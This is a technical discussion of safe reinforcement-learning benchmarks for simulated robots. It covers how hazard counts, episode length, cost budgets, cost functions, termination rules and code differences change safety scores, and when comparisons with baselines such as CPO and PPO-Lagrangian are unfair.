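This defence depends on the budget being well chosen. On Point Goal at Level 3 in CRAX, the rule ranks FOCOPS, with a return of 63.6 and a cost of 26.6, below PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 7.0 and a cost of 18.8. If the limit of 25 is a convention, exceeding it by 1.6 steps is a weak reason to rank FOCOPS below a method with a ninth of its return. Including a motionless robot in the results table as a baseline would at least show which safe methods had learned anything.

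*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single score for reward and safety can hide the trade-off between them. It starts instead with the Pareto set. An algorithm belongs to this set if no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower violation. The suite consists of industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power generators or blending chemicals, so its results have little bearing on robots, but its method of comparison would work for any benchmark.

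The Pareto set requires no assumption about how much safety is worth, but it may exclude very few algorithms, and membership is no evidence that a method is safe. In the 18-task Safety Gym results, it contains every algorithm of the five except PPO-Lagrangian, which has a lower return and a higher violation than TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO and TRPO are in the set although both ignore the safety constraint. In SafeOR-Gym, a Lagrangian version of SAC with PID control was in the Pareto set in three environments but met the budget of 25 in only one. CPO met the budget in four environments and was in the Pareto set in one.

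To choose among the algorithms in the set, Ramanujam and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$
S_\alpha=\alpha\tilde R-(1-\alpha)\tilde C.
$$

R̃ and C̃ are reward and violation, rescaled from 0 to 1 within each environment, and α is the weight on reward. A single fixed weight would have the same drawback as a fixed penalty in training, so Ramanujam and colleagues try 101 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 and pick the algorithm that comes first most often as the best.

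Applying this method to the Safety Gym averages, with both scores rescaled over all five algorithms, puts TRPO-Lagrangian first for 50 of the weights, TRPO for 43 and CPO for 8. TRPO comes a close second even though it does not account for safety, because the method counts weights near 1, where violations hardly matter, as much as weights near 0.

"Best" is also relative to the other algorithms compared. In three of the eight environments that Ramanujam and colleagues discuss, no algorithm combined a violation below 25 with a reward within 35% of the optimum, yet each environment still has a best performer. TRPO-Lagrangian was the best performer in three environments, including two of these.

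Ramanujam and colleagues also acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and so favour methods with high reward. Suppose the Safety Gym comparison included a sixth algorithm with a return of 0.5 and a violation of 10. It would be worse than CPO on both measures, but it would stretch the violation scale so far that the other five algorithms would look almost equally safe, and TRPO would then come first for 88 of the 101 weights. Adding it would not change the Pareto set or the order of the other five under the safety-first rule.

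## How does the environment variant change a safety score?

A task name such as PointGoal1 can refer to several versions of a task. They may differ in the number of hazards, the episode length, the rule for ending an episode early, or the way the simulator counts cost. Changing one of these settings can multiply an algorithm's cost several times, so a cost is hard to interpret without knowing the settings.

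The formula for expected episode cost shows where most of the settings enter. If T is the time limit and L is the number of steps an episode actually lasts, then

$$
\mathbb{E}[C]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}P(L\ge t)\;\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid L\ge t].
$$

The horizon is T, the termination rule affects P(L ≥ t), and the cost function determines c_t. Hazards, the robot's body, its sensors and the simulation step all affect which states the robot visits. The budget, which is not in the formula, determines whether a policy passes and changes what most constrained algorithms learn.

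Some changes to the environment affect only how the simulator scores a given drive, so a researcher can measure their effect by rescoring recorded episodes. Others also change the agent's behaviour, so measuring their effect requires new training runs.

### Hazards and difficulty levels

More hazards cover more of the floor, so a robot that keeps to the same routes spends more steps inside them. Placement also affects the score, because a robot may never enter a hazard in an empty corner but must either detour around one that lies between it and its goal or commit a violation.

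Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and kept everything else fixed. They trained OQ-SAC once for each hazard count and gave each policy their usual 100-episode test.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

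Tail cost rises with every increase in the number of hazards, leaving aside the policy trained with two. From four hazards to sixteen, tail cost per hazard rises from about 21 to 25.

The two-hazard policy failed to learn the task. It stayed within budget in 94 episodes, but the other six must have averaged a cost of at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116.2. A robot that occasionally got stuck in a hazard would produce this pattern.

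The share of episodes within budget, however, rises from 34% with eight hazards to 63% with sixteen, while the return falls by three quarters. The robot in the densest variant probably reached fewer goals and so made fewer dangerous trips, but its bad episodes were much worse.

Each setting was run with only one seed, so any of these results could be as unrepresentative as the two-hazard one appears to be. OQ-SAC also used the same penalty weight for every hazard count. A Lagrangian method would raise the penalty weight as cost increased, so its cost might rise less and its return might fall sooner.

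Benchmark suites usually group such changes into difficulty levels. In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym, Level 0 has no unsafe objects, Level 1 has some and Level 2 has many. The level can also change which contacts count as unsafe. In the Push task, hitting a pillar adds to the cost at Level 2 but not at Level 1.

A higher level does not always mean a higher cost, even for an agent that ignores safety. Ji and colleagues report these mean episode costs for ordinary PPO in Safety-Gymnasium, where Racecar is a model car with realistic steering:

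| Robot | Goal, Level 1 | Goal, Level 2 | Button, Level 1 | Button, Level 2 | Push, Level 1 | Push, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 48 | 159 | 151 | 167 | 58 | 43 |
| Car | 59 | 216 | 399 | 334 | 181 | 47 |
| Racecar | 106 | 158 | 343 | 284 | 58 | 214 |
| Ant | 45 | 166 | 111 | 95 | 48 | 139 |
| Doggo | 57 | 123 | 189 | 195 | 33 | 33 |

On Goal, all five robots have a higher cost at Level 2. On Button, three of them have a lower cost, and Car's cost on Push falls by about three quarters. These drops may occur because dense obstacles block robots from reaching other hazards. But the figures come from only ten evaluation runs over several seeds, so some of the drops may be due to chance.

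In CRAX, the levels change a different setting in each task. Tomilin and colleagues give the settings below, together with results for PPO.

| Task | Setting at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | PPO's mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 12 pass-through hazards; 8 and 8 solid ones; 12 and 8 solid ones | 100, 97, 193 |
| Point Push | goal moves at speed 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 228, 368, 461 |
| Point Circle | smaller arena at each level, with 0, 1, 2 hazards | 45, 99, 99 |
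| Reacher Reach | 4, 7, 10 hazards | 85, 74, 106 |
| Walker Pathway | gaps between hazards of up to 6, 4, 2 metres | 15, 22, 37 |
| Humanoid Height | height limit of 1.30, 1.15, 1.00 metres | 20, 52, 54 |
| Spider Lift | 2, 3, 4 feet must stay off the ground | 60, 59, 136 |
| Humanoid Velocity | speed limit of 1.41, 1.06, 0.71 metres per second | 1,153, 1,245, 607 |

"Level 3" therefore means different things on different tasks in the suite. PPO's cost at Level 3 is double its Level 1 cost on Push, but only 25% higher on Reach.

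The result for Humanoid Velocity looks odd because a stricter speed limit can never lower the cost of the same behavior. PPO does not use cost in training, so the limit has no effect on what it learns. The most likely explanation is that the Level 3 training runs went worse. PPO's return fell from 5,966 at Level 2 to 2,583 at Level 3, and a robot that runs badly breaks the speed limit less often.

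### Episode length

A longer episode gives the robot more time to incur cost. Scaling the cost budget with episode length keeps the permitted share of unsafe steps constant, but it does not make tail scores comparable across lengths.

Tetteh and Fleming use episodes of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25. They note that earlier tests of ORAC, the method they adapted into OQ-SAC, used versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with 400 steps and a budget of 10. Both combinations allow unsafe behaviour on 2.5% of steps.

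Suppose every step is unsafe with probability p = 0.025, independently of the others, so that the mean cost equals the budget. The number of unsafe steps in an episode then follows a binomial distribution. Under the usual normal approximation, the worst tenth of episodes averages about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

$$
\frac{\text{CVaR}_{0.1}}{d}\approx 1+1.755\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pT}}.
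$$

The ratio is about 1.55 for 400 steps and 1.35 for 1,000. The same behaviour looks worse in short episodes because random variation has fewer steps over which to average out.

Real violations cluster, because a robot inside a hazard at one step is usually still there at the next. If unsafe steps came in runs of 20 that started at random times, at the same overall rate of 2.5%, the ratios would be about 4.1 and 2.8. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results for OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian, tail cost is between four and about ten times the mean. Some of that spread probably comes from the random layouts, because an unlucky one can make a whole episode dangerous. No simple formula converts a tail cost from one horizon to another, so a researcher who needs the comparison should run the same policy at both lengths.

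Tomilin and colleagues keep CRAX's cost budget at 25 whether episodes last up to 200 steps (Reacher Reach), 500 (Spider Lift) or 2,000 (Humanoid Velocity). If each unsafe step had a cost of 1, that budget would allow violations on 12.5%, 5% and 1.25% of the steps in a full-length episode.

In the offline suite DSRL, Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks generally have shorter episodes than Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and their three cost budgets are half as large. A policy with a cost of 30 would have an average normalised cost of 1.75 under the Bullet-Safety-Gym budgets, which counts as unsafe, but 0.875 under the Safety-Gymnasium budgets, which counts as safe.

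### Budgets that do and do not bind

Changing the budget can change whether a trained policy counts as safe. It also affects training, because a constrained algorithm aims for the budget it is given.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on CRAX with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The algorithm adapted to each budget on every task, but lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it to 35 increased it. Two papers that used different budgets could therefore report different returns for the same algorithm, and adjusting the returns in proportion to the budgets would not remove the gap.

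If an agent that ignores cost still meets the budget, the budget does not bind, and meeting it doesn't show that an algorithm can enforce a constraint. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, met the budget on two Level 1 tasks in CRAX, with mean costs of 15.0 (Walker Pathway) and 20.2 (Humanoid Height). Tighter settings made the budget bind on both tasks by Level 3.

Whether a budget binds also depends on the algorithm used to check. Tomilin and colleagues found that unconstrained SAC exceeded the budget on Humanoid Height at Level 1, where PPO had stayed within it. An unconstrained agent's low cost may mean only that it has not found the dangerous way to earn more reward. Since these are mean costs, a limit of 25 on tail cost could still bind for PPO.

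A cost budget that ordinary PPO exceeds can be easy or hard to meet. In Ji and colleagues' results, ordinary PPO exceeds the budget of 25 on all 46 single-agent tasks, but its cost ranges from 33 on Doggo Push to 960 on Humanoid Velocity. Meeting the budget means removing about a quarter of the cost on Doggo Push and 97% of it on Humanoid Velocity.

### The form of the cost function

The simulator can assign different costs to the same recorded drive, depending on how it counts violations. Suppose a robot spends 20 steps inside a hazard while touching a vase, and both are violations. If the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to any unsafe step, the episode cost is 20, which is within a budget of 25. If it instead adds 1 for each violation in a step, the episode cost is 40, which is over the budget.

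Safety Gym supports both rules, and Ray and colleagues chose the 0-or-1 version for their benchmark. Ji and colleagues object that this version discards information and makes it harder for an agent to learn about several constraints at once. They also argue that knocking a vase away quickly should incur a higher cost than nudging it, which would require a graded cost.

CRAX mixes graded and fixed costs even within one task. In Point Goal, the cost of a round pass-through hazard rises from zero at the edge to a maximum at the centre, while a cubic hazard incurs its full cost anywhere inside. For a robot equally likely to be anywhere in a round hazard, the average cost is one third of the maximum. Cubic hazards appear only at Level 3, so part of the jump in PPO's cost between Levels 2 and 3 may come from the shape of the hazards rather than their number.

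The weight on each violation matters as much as its form. Tomilin and colleagues show PPO circling outside the permitted arena for a whole 1,000-step episode of Point Circle at Level 3, where its mean cost is 99.4, which implies a cost of about 0.1 per step outside. A budget of 25 would then let the robot spend about a quarter of the episode out of bounds, ten times the share allowed when an unsafe step costs 1.

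In Spider Lift, the cost counts every restricted foot that touches the ground. PPO's cost more than doubled between Levels 2 and 3, from 59 to 136, while its return barely changed. The robot may have walked in much the same way at both levels, with more of its footsteps counting toward the cost at Level 3.

### Ending an episode early

If each step costs at most 1, an episode's cost cannot exceed its number of steps. When a fall ends the episode after 20 steps, the robot is therefore within a budget of 25 even if it broke the rule at every step. In the modified tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the first violation ends the episode, so the cost cannot exceed 1.

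HalfCheetah and Walker2d are both two-dimensional, two-legged runners with a speed limit, but they usually have different termination rules. In CRAX, which follows the standard convention, a Walker2d episode ends when the torso drops too low, rises too high or tilts too far, while a HalfCheetah episode always continues to the time limit.

In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 on HalfCheetah and 1.6 on Walker2d, and PPO-Lagrangian had mean costs of 548 and 52. The lower costs on Walker2d could mean that these algorithms control its speed better, or that the walker kept falling and ending episodes early. SAC-Lagrangian's return on Walker2d varied greatly between seeds, as it would if the walker fell early in some runs. Mean episode lengths would help to distinguish the two explanations.

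Termination has little effect on the cost of a robot that runs well. Ji and colleagues report that ordinary PPO had a cost of 900 on Walker2d and 933 on HalfCheetah, out of a possible 1,000.

Ending the episode when the agent falls also affects what the agent learns, because a fall cuts off future reward as well as future cost. If the penalty on future cost outweighs the remaining reward, falling early can be the best strategy. Walker Pathway in CRAX counters this by adding a separate cost for a fall.

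Early falls can also reduce the total cost an algorithm allows in an episode during training. The Lagrangian and penalty methods in CRAX use a per-step limit, equal to the budget divided by the full episode length. On Walker Pathway, this limit is 25/2,000, or 0.0125. If training compares it with the average cost of the steps taken, a robot that falls after 500 steps can incur a total cost of only about 6 before the penalty rises.

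### Robot, sensors and time step

Changing the robot on the same task can alter both how dangerous the task is and whether the agent learns it. At Level 1 of the Button task, ordinary PPO's cost was 111 with Ant and 399 with Car. Racecar's cost on Goal was about twice Point's.

A robot that is hard to control can make a constrained algorithm look very safe. On Goal at Level 2 with Doggo, Ji and colleagues report a cost of exactly zero for seven of eight constrained algorithms. None of the eight had a return above 0.3, while PPO's was 42. With Car on the same task and level, the eight algorithms' costs ranged from 17 to 126. Doggo's costs were most likely zero because the robot rarely went anywhere.

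Action scaling is also part of the robot. Ray and colleagues set it partly by hand and caution that their choices may not be the best. They note that it can matter especially for methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, because rescaling the steering or the motors changes which action is nearest.

Changing an agent's sensors doesn't change the cost function, but it can limit what the agent is able to avoid. Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms on CRAX with camera images instead of the usual readings of the robot's motion and surroundings. On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, every method earned less reward with a camera mounted on the robot, and even less with one that viewed the robot from outside. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the cost budget, particularly with the outside camera. On the other five tasks, no method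 learned a meaningful policy from images, not even PPO, so a low cost there would not be evidence of safety.

The length of the simulation step determines how much time one unit of cost represents. CRAX's Point robot acts every 0.008 seconds and its Spider robot every 0.05 seconds. A budget of 25 unsafe steps therefore allows 0.2 seconds of unsafe behavior for Point and 1.25 seconds for Spider.

Suppose a researcher halves Point's time step and doubles the number of steps, so an episode still lasts eight seconds. If the robot drives exactly as before, its cost in hazards doubles. If the researcher keeps 1,000 steps instead, the cost stays roughly the same, but the episode covers only four seconds and the robot reaches about half as many goals.

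A shorter time step can also make the agent more short-sighted. With a discount factor of 0.99, consequences 100 steps away count about 37% as much as immediate ones. For Point, 100 steps is 0.8 seconds at the original step but only 0.4 seconds after halving it.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's robots and tasks. Papers often shorten the names of the environments in both suites to labels such as PointGoal1, but the tasks are not identical. These are the differences described by Ray and colleagues and Ji and colleagues that could affect a score:

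| Setting | Safety Gym | Safety-Gymnasium | Possible effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous violations | cost of 1 in total | costs added together | same behaviour scores the same or higher |
| Point and Car | original physical parameters | adjusted to reduce oscillation | steadier driving near hazards |
| Optional ray-traced lidar | misses low objects | fault corrected | agent can avoid more objects |
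| Link to the MuJoCo physics engine | through an outdated package | direct, with newer versions | small differences in motion and contact |

The change in how simultaneous violations are counted has the most predictable effect on the direction of the score. It matters most in crowded Level 2 tasks, where a robot is more likely to break two rules at once. The lidar fault should matter less, because Safety Gym's tasks use a different kind of simulated lidar by default. Ji and colleagues do not test how much any of these changes affects a trained agent's cost. Training agents with the same code on both versions, then rescoring the results with the 0-or-1 rule, would separate the effect of the cost function from the effects of the other differences.

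Safety Gym's benchmark has no counterpart to the speed-limit tasks, so their limits have to be compared with those of another suite. Ji and colleagues give the formula for the speed cost but not the limits. According to Tomilin and colleagues, the limit in SafetyAntVelocity-v1 is 2.62 metres per second, the same as at Level 1 of CRAX's Ant task. CRAX lowers the limit to 1.97 at Level 2 and 1.31 at Level 3, so an Ant running steadily at 2 metres per second would incur no cost at Level 1 but a cost at every step at Levels 2 and 3.

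The safety score also depends on how the environment defines speed. Safety-Gymnasium measures Ant's speed in any direction across the floor. An Ant moving at 2 metres per second forwards and 2 sideways has a speed of 2.83, which exceeds the limit of 2.62. A suite that measured only forward speed would record no violation.

### CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium

CRAX's navigation and speed-limit tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, but Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the navigation tasks harder and warn that scores on them are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores. Point Goal and Point Push have more goals and denser hazards, in several shapes and sizes, inside a walled arena. On the first level of Point Goal, ordinary PPO has a cost of 100 in CRAX and 48 in Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium results, although both suites use a budget of 25.

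Ant Velocity was easier to match because the task consists of little more than the robot and a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on both suites for two million steps with ten seeds, using 1,000-step episodes, a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second and a budget of 25. They used the implementation of the algorithm in OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, for Safety-Gymnasium and their own for CRAX.

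Both versions ended with a return close to 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. The CRAX agent reached its final return after about 1.0 million steps and the other after 1.9 million. The CRAX agent also exceeded the budget by less during training. Scores for safety during training would therefore favour the CRAX run, even though the final scores were almost the same.

Tomilin and colleagues call the test a sanity check and attribute the remaining gaps to differences in contact physics and in how the algorithm was implemented. The agreement in final cost is weak evidence that the simulators behave alike, because a Lagrangian method pushes cost towards the budget on any task where the budget binds. The matching returns are only slightly better evidence, because an Ant that is rewarded mainly for forward speed and has to stay near 2.62 metres per second should earn a similar amount in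 either simulator.

A stricter test would run one trained Ant policy in both simulators without further training. This would remove the differences between the two learning algorithms, so any change in cost would come from the environments.

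## When is a comparison with safe-RL baselines unfair?

A baseline is an existing algorithm that researchers run alongside a new one to measure what the new one adds. The comparison is unfair when the gap in scores comes from something else, such as a different version of the task, longer training or more careful tuning. It is also unfair when the baseline scores worse on a constraint it was not designed to satisfy.

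### Borrowed scores and unequal training

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves running it again, but differences in task settings can change the score severalfold. CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium both include Point Goal with a cost budget of 25. At Level 1 in CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a large set of Safety-Gymnasium results, it has a return of 13.0 and a cost of 25.8. A new method with a return of 25 in CRAX would look almost twice as good as PPO-Lagrangian if its designer used the Safety-Gymnasium figure, but clearly worse if the designer ran PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX.

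Those two results also come from training runs of very different lengths, 500 million steps in CRAX and 10 million in OmniSafe's tests. Training length alone can reverse a ranking. OmniSafe publishes two tables of returns for algorithms that ignore cost. On the Humanoid speed-limit task, natural policy gradient, an older method, beats PPO by 3,839 to 1,106 in the first table but loses by 8,055 to 9,116 in the second. The second table reports returns after 10 million steps. The first doesn't state a training length, but it probably comes from the one-million-step runs for which OmniSafe also publishes curves. Using 1,106 as PPO's score in a ten-million-step comparison would understate its return about eightfold.

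Even when two algorithms train for the same number of steps, one may learn from each step more times than the other. Tomilin and colleagues trained both PPO and SAC for 500 million steps. PPO made six passes over each batch of experience and then discarded it, while SAC kept recent experience in a buffer and used each step about 16 times on average. On Reacher Reach, SAC's run took 41 minutes and PPO's took 13. For a physical robot, it is more useful to equalise the number of steps, because each one is a movement that could go wrong. In a simulator, computing time may matter more.

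The cost budget should also be the same for every method, since a tighter budget lowers the return. Even with the same budget, some methods may use less of it than others. On Point Goal, SAC-Lagrangian had a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian, but it settled at a cost of 5.4, while PPO-Lagrangian used most of the budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian's unused budget may therefore explain some of the gap in return.

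### How tuning changed the ranking in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues took most of their hyperparameters from Brax, a fast robot simulator whose defaults suit unconstrained locomotion tasks. They then tested how much those choices mattered by changing one hyperparameter at a time on three Level 1 tasks, with three seeds each.

One of these settings is PPO's clip, ε. PPO makes actions that turned out well more likely, but clipping removes the incentive for a single update to move an action's probability outside 1 − ε to 1 + ε times its old value. Lowering ε from 0.3 to 0.1 therefore makes the policy change more gradually. Another setting, the entropy coefficient, controls how strongly PPO rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration.

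The table gives returns on Point Push after 300 million steps. Mean episode costs were between 21.1 and 26.4 throughout.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults (clip 0.3, entropy 0.005) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | does not use a clip |
| Entropy 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
| Entropy 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |

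FOCOPS is well ahead with the default settings. Lowering the clip raises the other three methods' scores from 25–34 to about 81, past FOCOPS, with almost no change in cost. The main CRAX results keep the clip at 0.3, so FOCOPS's win on this task depends on a setting that FOCOPS doesn't use.

The entropy rows show why giving every method the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. With an entropy coefficient of 0, FOCOPS earns more than five times as much reward as any other method, but with 0.02 it earns less than half as much.

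The low-clip results also cast doubt on PPO as a reference for the return possible without a constraint. In the main results, unconstrained PPO with a clip of 0.3 had a return of 64.5 on Point Push. The three constrained methods with the lower clip had higher returns while keeping their costs near 25. PPO itself would probably improve with a lower clip, but the sweep did not include PPO. Until someone tests this, the gap between PPO and a constrained method is a poor estimate of how much the constraint reduces return.

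Tomilin and colleagues also tuned FOCOPS. Relaxing the setting that keeps its new policy close to the old one raised its return on Point Push to 71.2 after 500 million steps, which is still below 81 despite the longer training run. They tried 13 to 15 configurations of each of the four methods, so the tuning effort was nearly equal. On Point Goal, the best results of all four were within about one point of each other. On Reacher Reach, FOCOPS kept the lead, with 131.0 against 117.3 for the next best, though its best score again came from a longer run. FOCOPS's advantage is therefore much less general than it appears under the default settings.

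By comparison, the settings for the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on cost, had a modest effect. PPO-Lagrangian's learning rate sets how quickly this weight changes. At rates of 3, 10 and 30, its return on Point Push was 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7, and its cost stayed between 24.9 and 25.2. On Reacher Reach, a rate of 30 lowered the return from 56.8 to 40.6 and raised the cost from 24.0 to 28.3. The PID version's cost on Point Goal rose from 25.1 to 28.3 when Tomilin and colleagues cut its main gain from 10 to 1.

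This matters for papers that propose a new way of updating the multiplier. If the clip is tuned for the new method but left at its default for the baseline, the tuning could account for more of the improvement than the new update rule does.

Sauté RL was the most sensitive method. On Point Goal, raising the discount factor for its remaining budget from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced the cost from 93.6 to 0.2, but also reduced the return from 34.6 to −0.6. A researcher could therefore make Sauté RL look unsafe or ineffective by changing this one setting.

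A comparison at default settings can support a claim about how the software performs as supplied, since many users never change the defaults. It doesn't justify a claim that one algorithm is better than another.

### The same algorithm in different code

Two programs with the same algorithm's name can behave differently, because a paper rarely fixes every detail of the code. OmniSafe's developers compared their versions of standard algorithms with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, two general reinforcement-learning libraries. These are some of the average returns:

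| Algorithm and robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| PPO, Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| TRPO, HalfCheetah | 3,313 | 4,256 | 7,185 |

No library is best throughout, so a designer could make a new method look better by taking the baseline from whichever library does worst on the chosen task. However, the results vary a lot between runs, and Stable-Baselines3's TRPO score on HalfCheetah has a standard deviation of 3,651, about half its mean. The comparison also covers only return, and only algorithms that ignore cost. It shows that code can greatly affect return, but it doesn't measure how much code changes a safety score.

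Tomilin and colleagues traced one such difference when they ran PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Their code squeezes each action into the permitted range before sending it to the robot. OmniSafe's code sends raw values, which the simulator clips only after computing the penalty for effort. The OmniSafe agent therefore began training with a return of about −175, compared with −10 for the CRAX agent. The gap closed during training, but it would affect any score that covers the whole run.

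Published results for CPO conflict more seriously. In Safety Gym's 2019 results, CPO kept most of PPO's return but exceeded the cost budget on nearly all tasks. In Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 evaluation, its mean cost on PointGoal1 was 19, within the budget of 25, but its return was only 2.9. OmniSafe's version had a return of 20.5 and a cost of 28.8 on the same task.

Training length is probably part of the explanation. OmniSafe and Safety Gym trained the Point robot for 10 million steps, about ten times as long as Tetteh and Fleming did. A robot that has barely learned to reach goals passes hazards less often, so a low mean cost at that stage is weak evidence that CPO can enforce the budget once the robot performs the task well.

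But short training cannot be the whole explanation, because TRPO-Lagrangian scored 25.7 in the same evaluation. Its mean cost was 47, nearly twice the budget. When CPO is over budget, it takes steps that only reduce cost, so it may have missed early progress on the task that TRPO-Lagrangian made by violating the constraint.

The type of task matters too. In OmniSafe's results, CPO's mean cost is within budget on all six speed-limit tasks and over budget on all eight navigation tasks. Safety Gym's benchmark had only navigation tasks, so CPO's poor results there are weak evidence of how it performs on speed-limit tasks.

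The size of the violation also differs between the two sets of navigation results. Scoring OmniSafe's figures as Safety Gym does, as fractions of PPO's, gives CPO an average of 16% of PPO's excess cost with Point and Car, compared with about 36% in 2019. OmniSafe's CPO also kept only 27% of PPO's return on these tasks, while Safety Gym's kept 78% across all 18 of its tasks. The sets of tasks differ, but the gap in return is large enough to suggest that the two versions of CPO balance reward and cost differently. The cause could be the code, the changes to the environment or both. Running one version of CPO in both suites, and recording its scores after one million and ten million steps, would separate these explanations.

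### A baseline judged by another method's constraint

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) compares CPO with a method that aims never to violate the constraint. In the simulation, a vehicle learns to turn right by controlling its steering angle, and its sideways speed and rate of turn must stay in a safe region.

The new method combines REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, with a correction that can overrule its steering commands. The correction uses a barrier function, φ, which is positive only in safe states. When φ drops to a chosen threshold, the correction works out how the vehicle is drifting from its latest motion and steering command, then picks a command that makes φ rise at or above a chosen rate. Ray, Nakahira and Kar prove that a vehicle starting inside the region set by this threshold never leaves it, provided the controller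 acts continuously and their assumptions about the dynamics hold.

They trained each agent for 500 episodes and repeated the experiment ten times. CPO spent less time in unsafe states during training than plain REINFORCE, but only the new method spent none. After training, CPO needed about 80 steps to complete the turn, compared with 47 to 50 for REINFORCE and a similar number for the new method.

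The two safe methods had different aims and different information:

| | New method | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | no unsafe state at any time | average discounted cost of at most 0.01 |
| Knowledge of the safe region | its boundary, through the barrier function | only the costs it incurs |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | the direction in which steering changes the state, and a rough estimate of the strength | none |
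| Correction of unsafe commands | yes | no |

CPO learns which states are unsafe only by entering them, so it could not have matched a record of zero violations during training. The experiment shows what the extra knowledge and the correction can achieve together, but not that the new method learns better from the same information.

The cost function put CPO at a further disadvantage. With the published constants, the cost at each step depends on the barrier function as follows:

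$$
c=\min\left(\frac{200-\varphi}{1000},\;0.1\right).
$$

The vehicle is safe while φ is above zero, but CPO incurs a cost whenever φ is below 200, and that cost reaches its maximum of 0.1 when φ falls to 100. Below 100, a state well inside the safe region has the same cost as one far outside it, so the cost gives CPO no information about where the boundary lies. The limit of 0.01 is very strict, because a single step at maximum cost at the start of an episode is already ten times the limit. It is also lenient, because it applies to an average, so a small share of episodes could still include unsafe steps. The share of time spent in unsafe states therefore does not show whether CPO met its cost limit.

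Some of the published constants also look wrong. Under them, the vehicle starts far outside the safe region, so it could not have zero violations from the first step. The correction threshold is 500, but φ can never exceed 200, so a controller that followed it literally would overrule every command. These may be misprints or inconsistent units, but they make the result hard to check.

The same paper includes a better-matched comparison, which tests the correction on a simpler one-dimensional system against five methods from adaptive control that also try to keep an uncertain system safe. Only the new correction kept the system safe from the start. The system began at 0.1999 with a safe limit of 0.2, so the test strongly favours a method that needs almost no data before it can act. That is an advantage in an emergency, but starting further from the limit would give the other methods time to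 learn.

### Filters during training and testing

If a method trains with a safety filter, its test score depends on whether the filter is still running. Ray, Nakahira and Kar did not test their trained network without the filter. REINFORCE updated the network using the reward that followed the corrected command, with no penalty for proposing an unsafe one. Training therefore did little to push the network to be safe on its own, and the zero violations during training are evidence only about the network and filter together.

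OmniSafe's results include a simpler safeguard, early termination, that was almost certainly active during testing. On several navigation tasks, its early-termination methods have a mean cost of exactly 25.00 with a standard deviation of zero, probably because each episode stops when its cost reaches the limit. These policies would meet a mean cost limit of 25, but they would reach it in every episode, and their costs could be much higher if the robot kept going. Their costs are therefore not directly comparable with those of CPO, whose episodes continue after the cost exceeds the limit.

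Where the filter sits during training can also affect the result. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied action projection. If the policy proposes action u in state x, the filter executes

$$
\Phi(x,u)=\arg\min_{\tilde u}\ \tfrac12\lVert \tilde u-u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to } \tilde u \text{ being safe in state } x.
$$

One option is to treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent learns about it only through its effects. The other is to build it into the policy, as Yun and colleagues do, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one.

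Both options suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose the safe limit on the Point robot's forward force is 0.3. The filter turns proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 into the same action, so they earn the same reward, and the agent can't tell that 0.5 was closer to being safe. With the filter inside the policy, a small change to either proposal has no effect on the executed action, so the learning signal in that direction is zero. With the filter in the environment, the agent relies on a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each proposal. The critic's predictions are imperfect and may still slope towards the safe actions, which can help the agent learn.

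They tested both placements on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy-management task, with seven training runs per configuration. The effect depended on the learning algorithm. For A2C, which samples its actions at random and whose critic rates states rather than actions, the two placements are mathematically equivalent and gave the same test return. For TD3, which always chooses the same action in a given state, placing the filter in the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never learned the task.

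Extra training signals that discourage unsafe proposals largely fixed this problem. With them, at least one version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the improved environment version on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. The policy approach also had more chances to score well, because Markgraf and colleagues tried two remedies for it and only one for the filter in the environment, each at four strengths, and highlighted the best strength for each.

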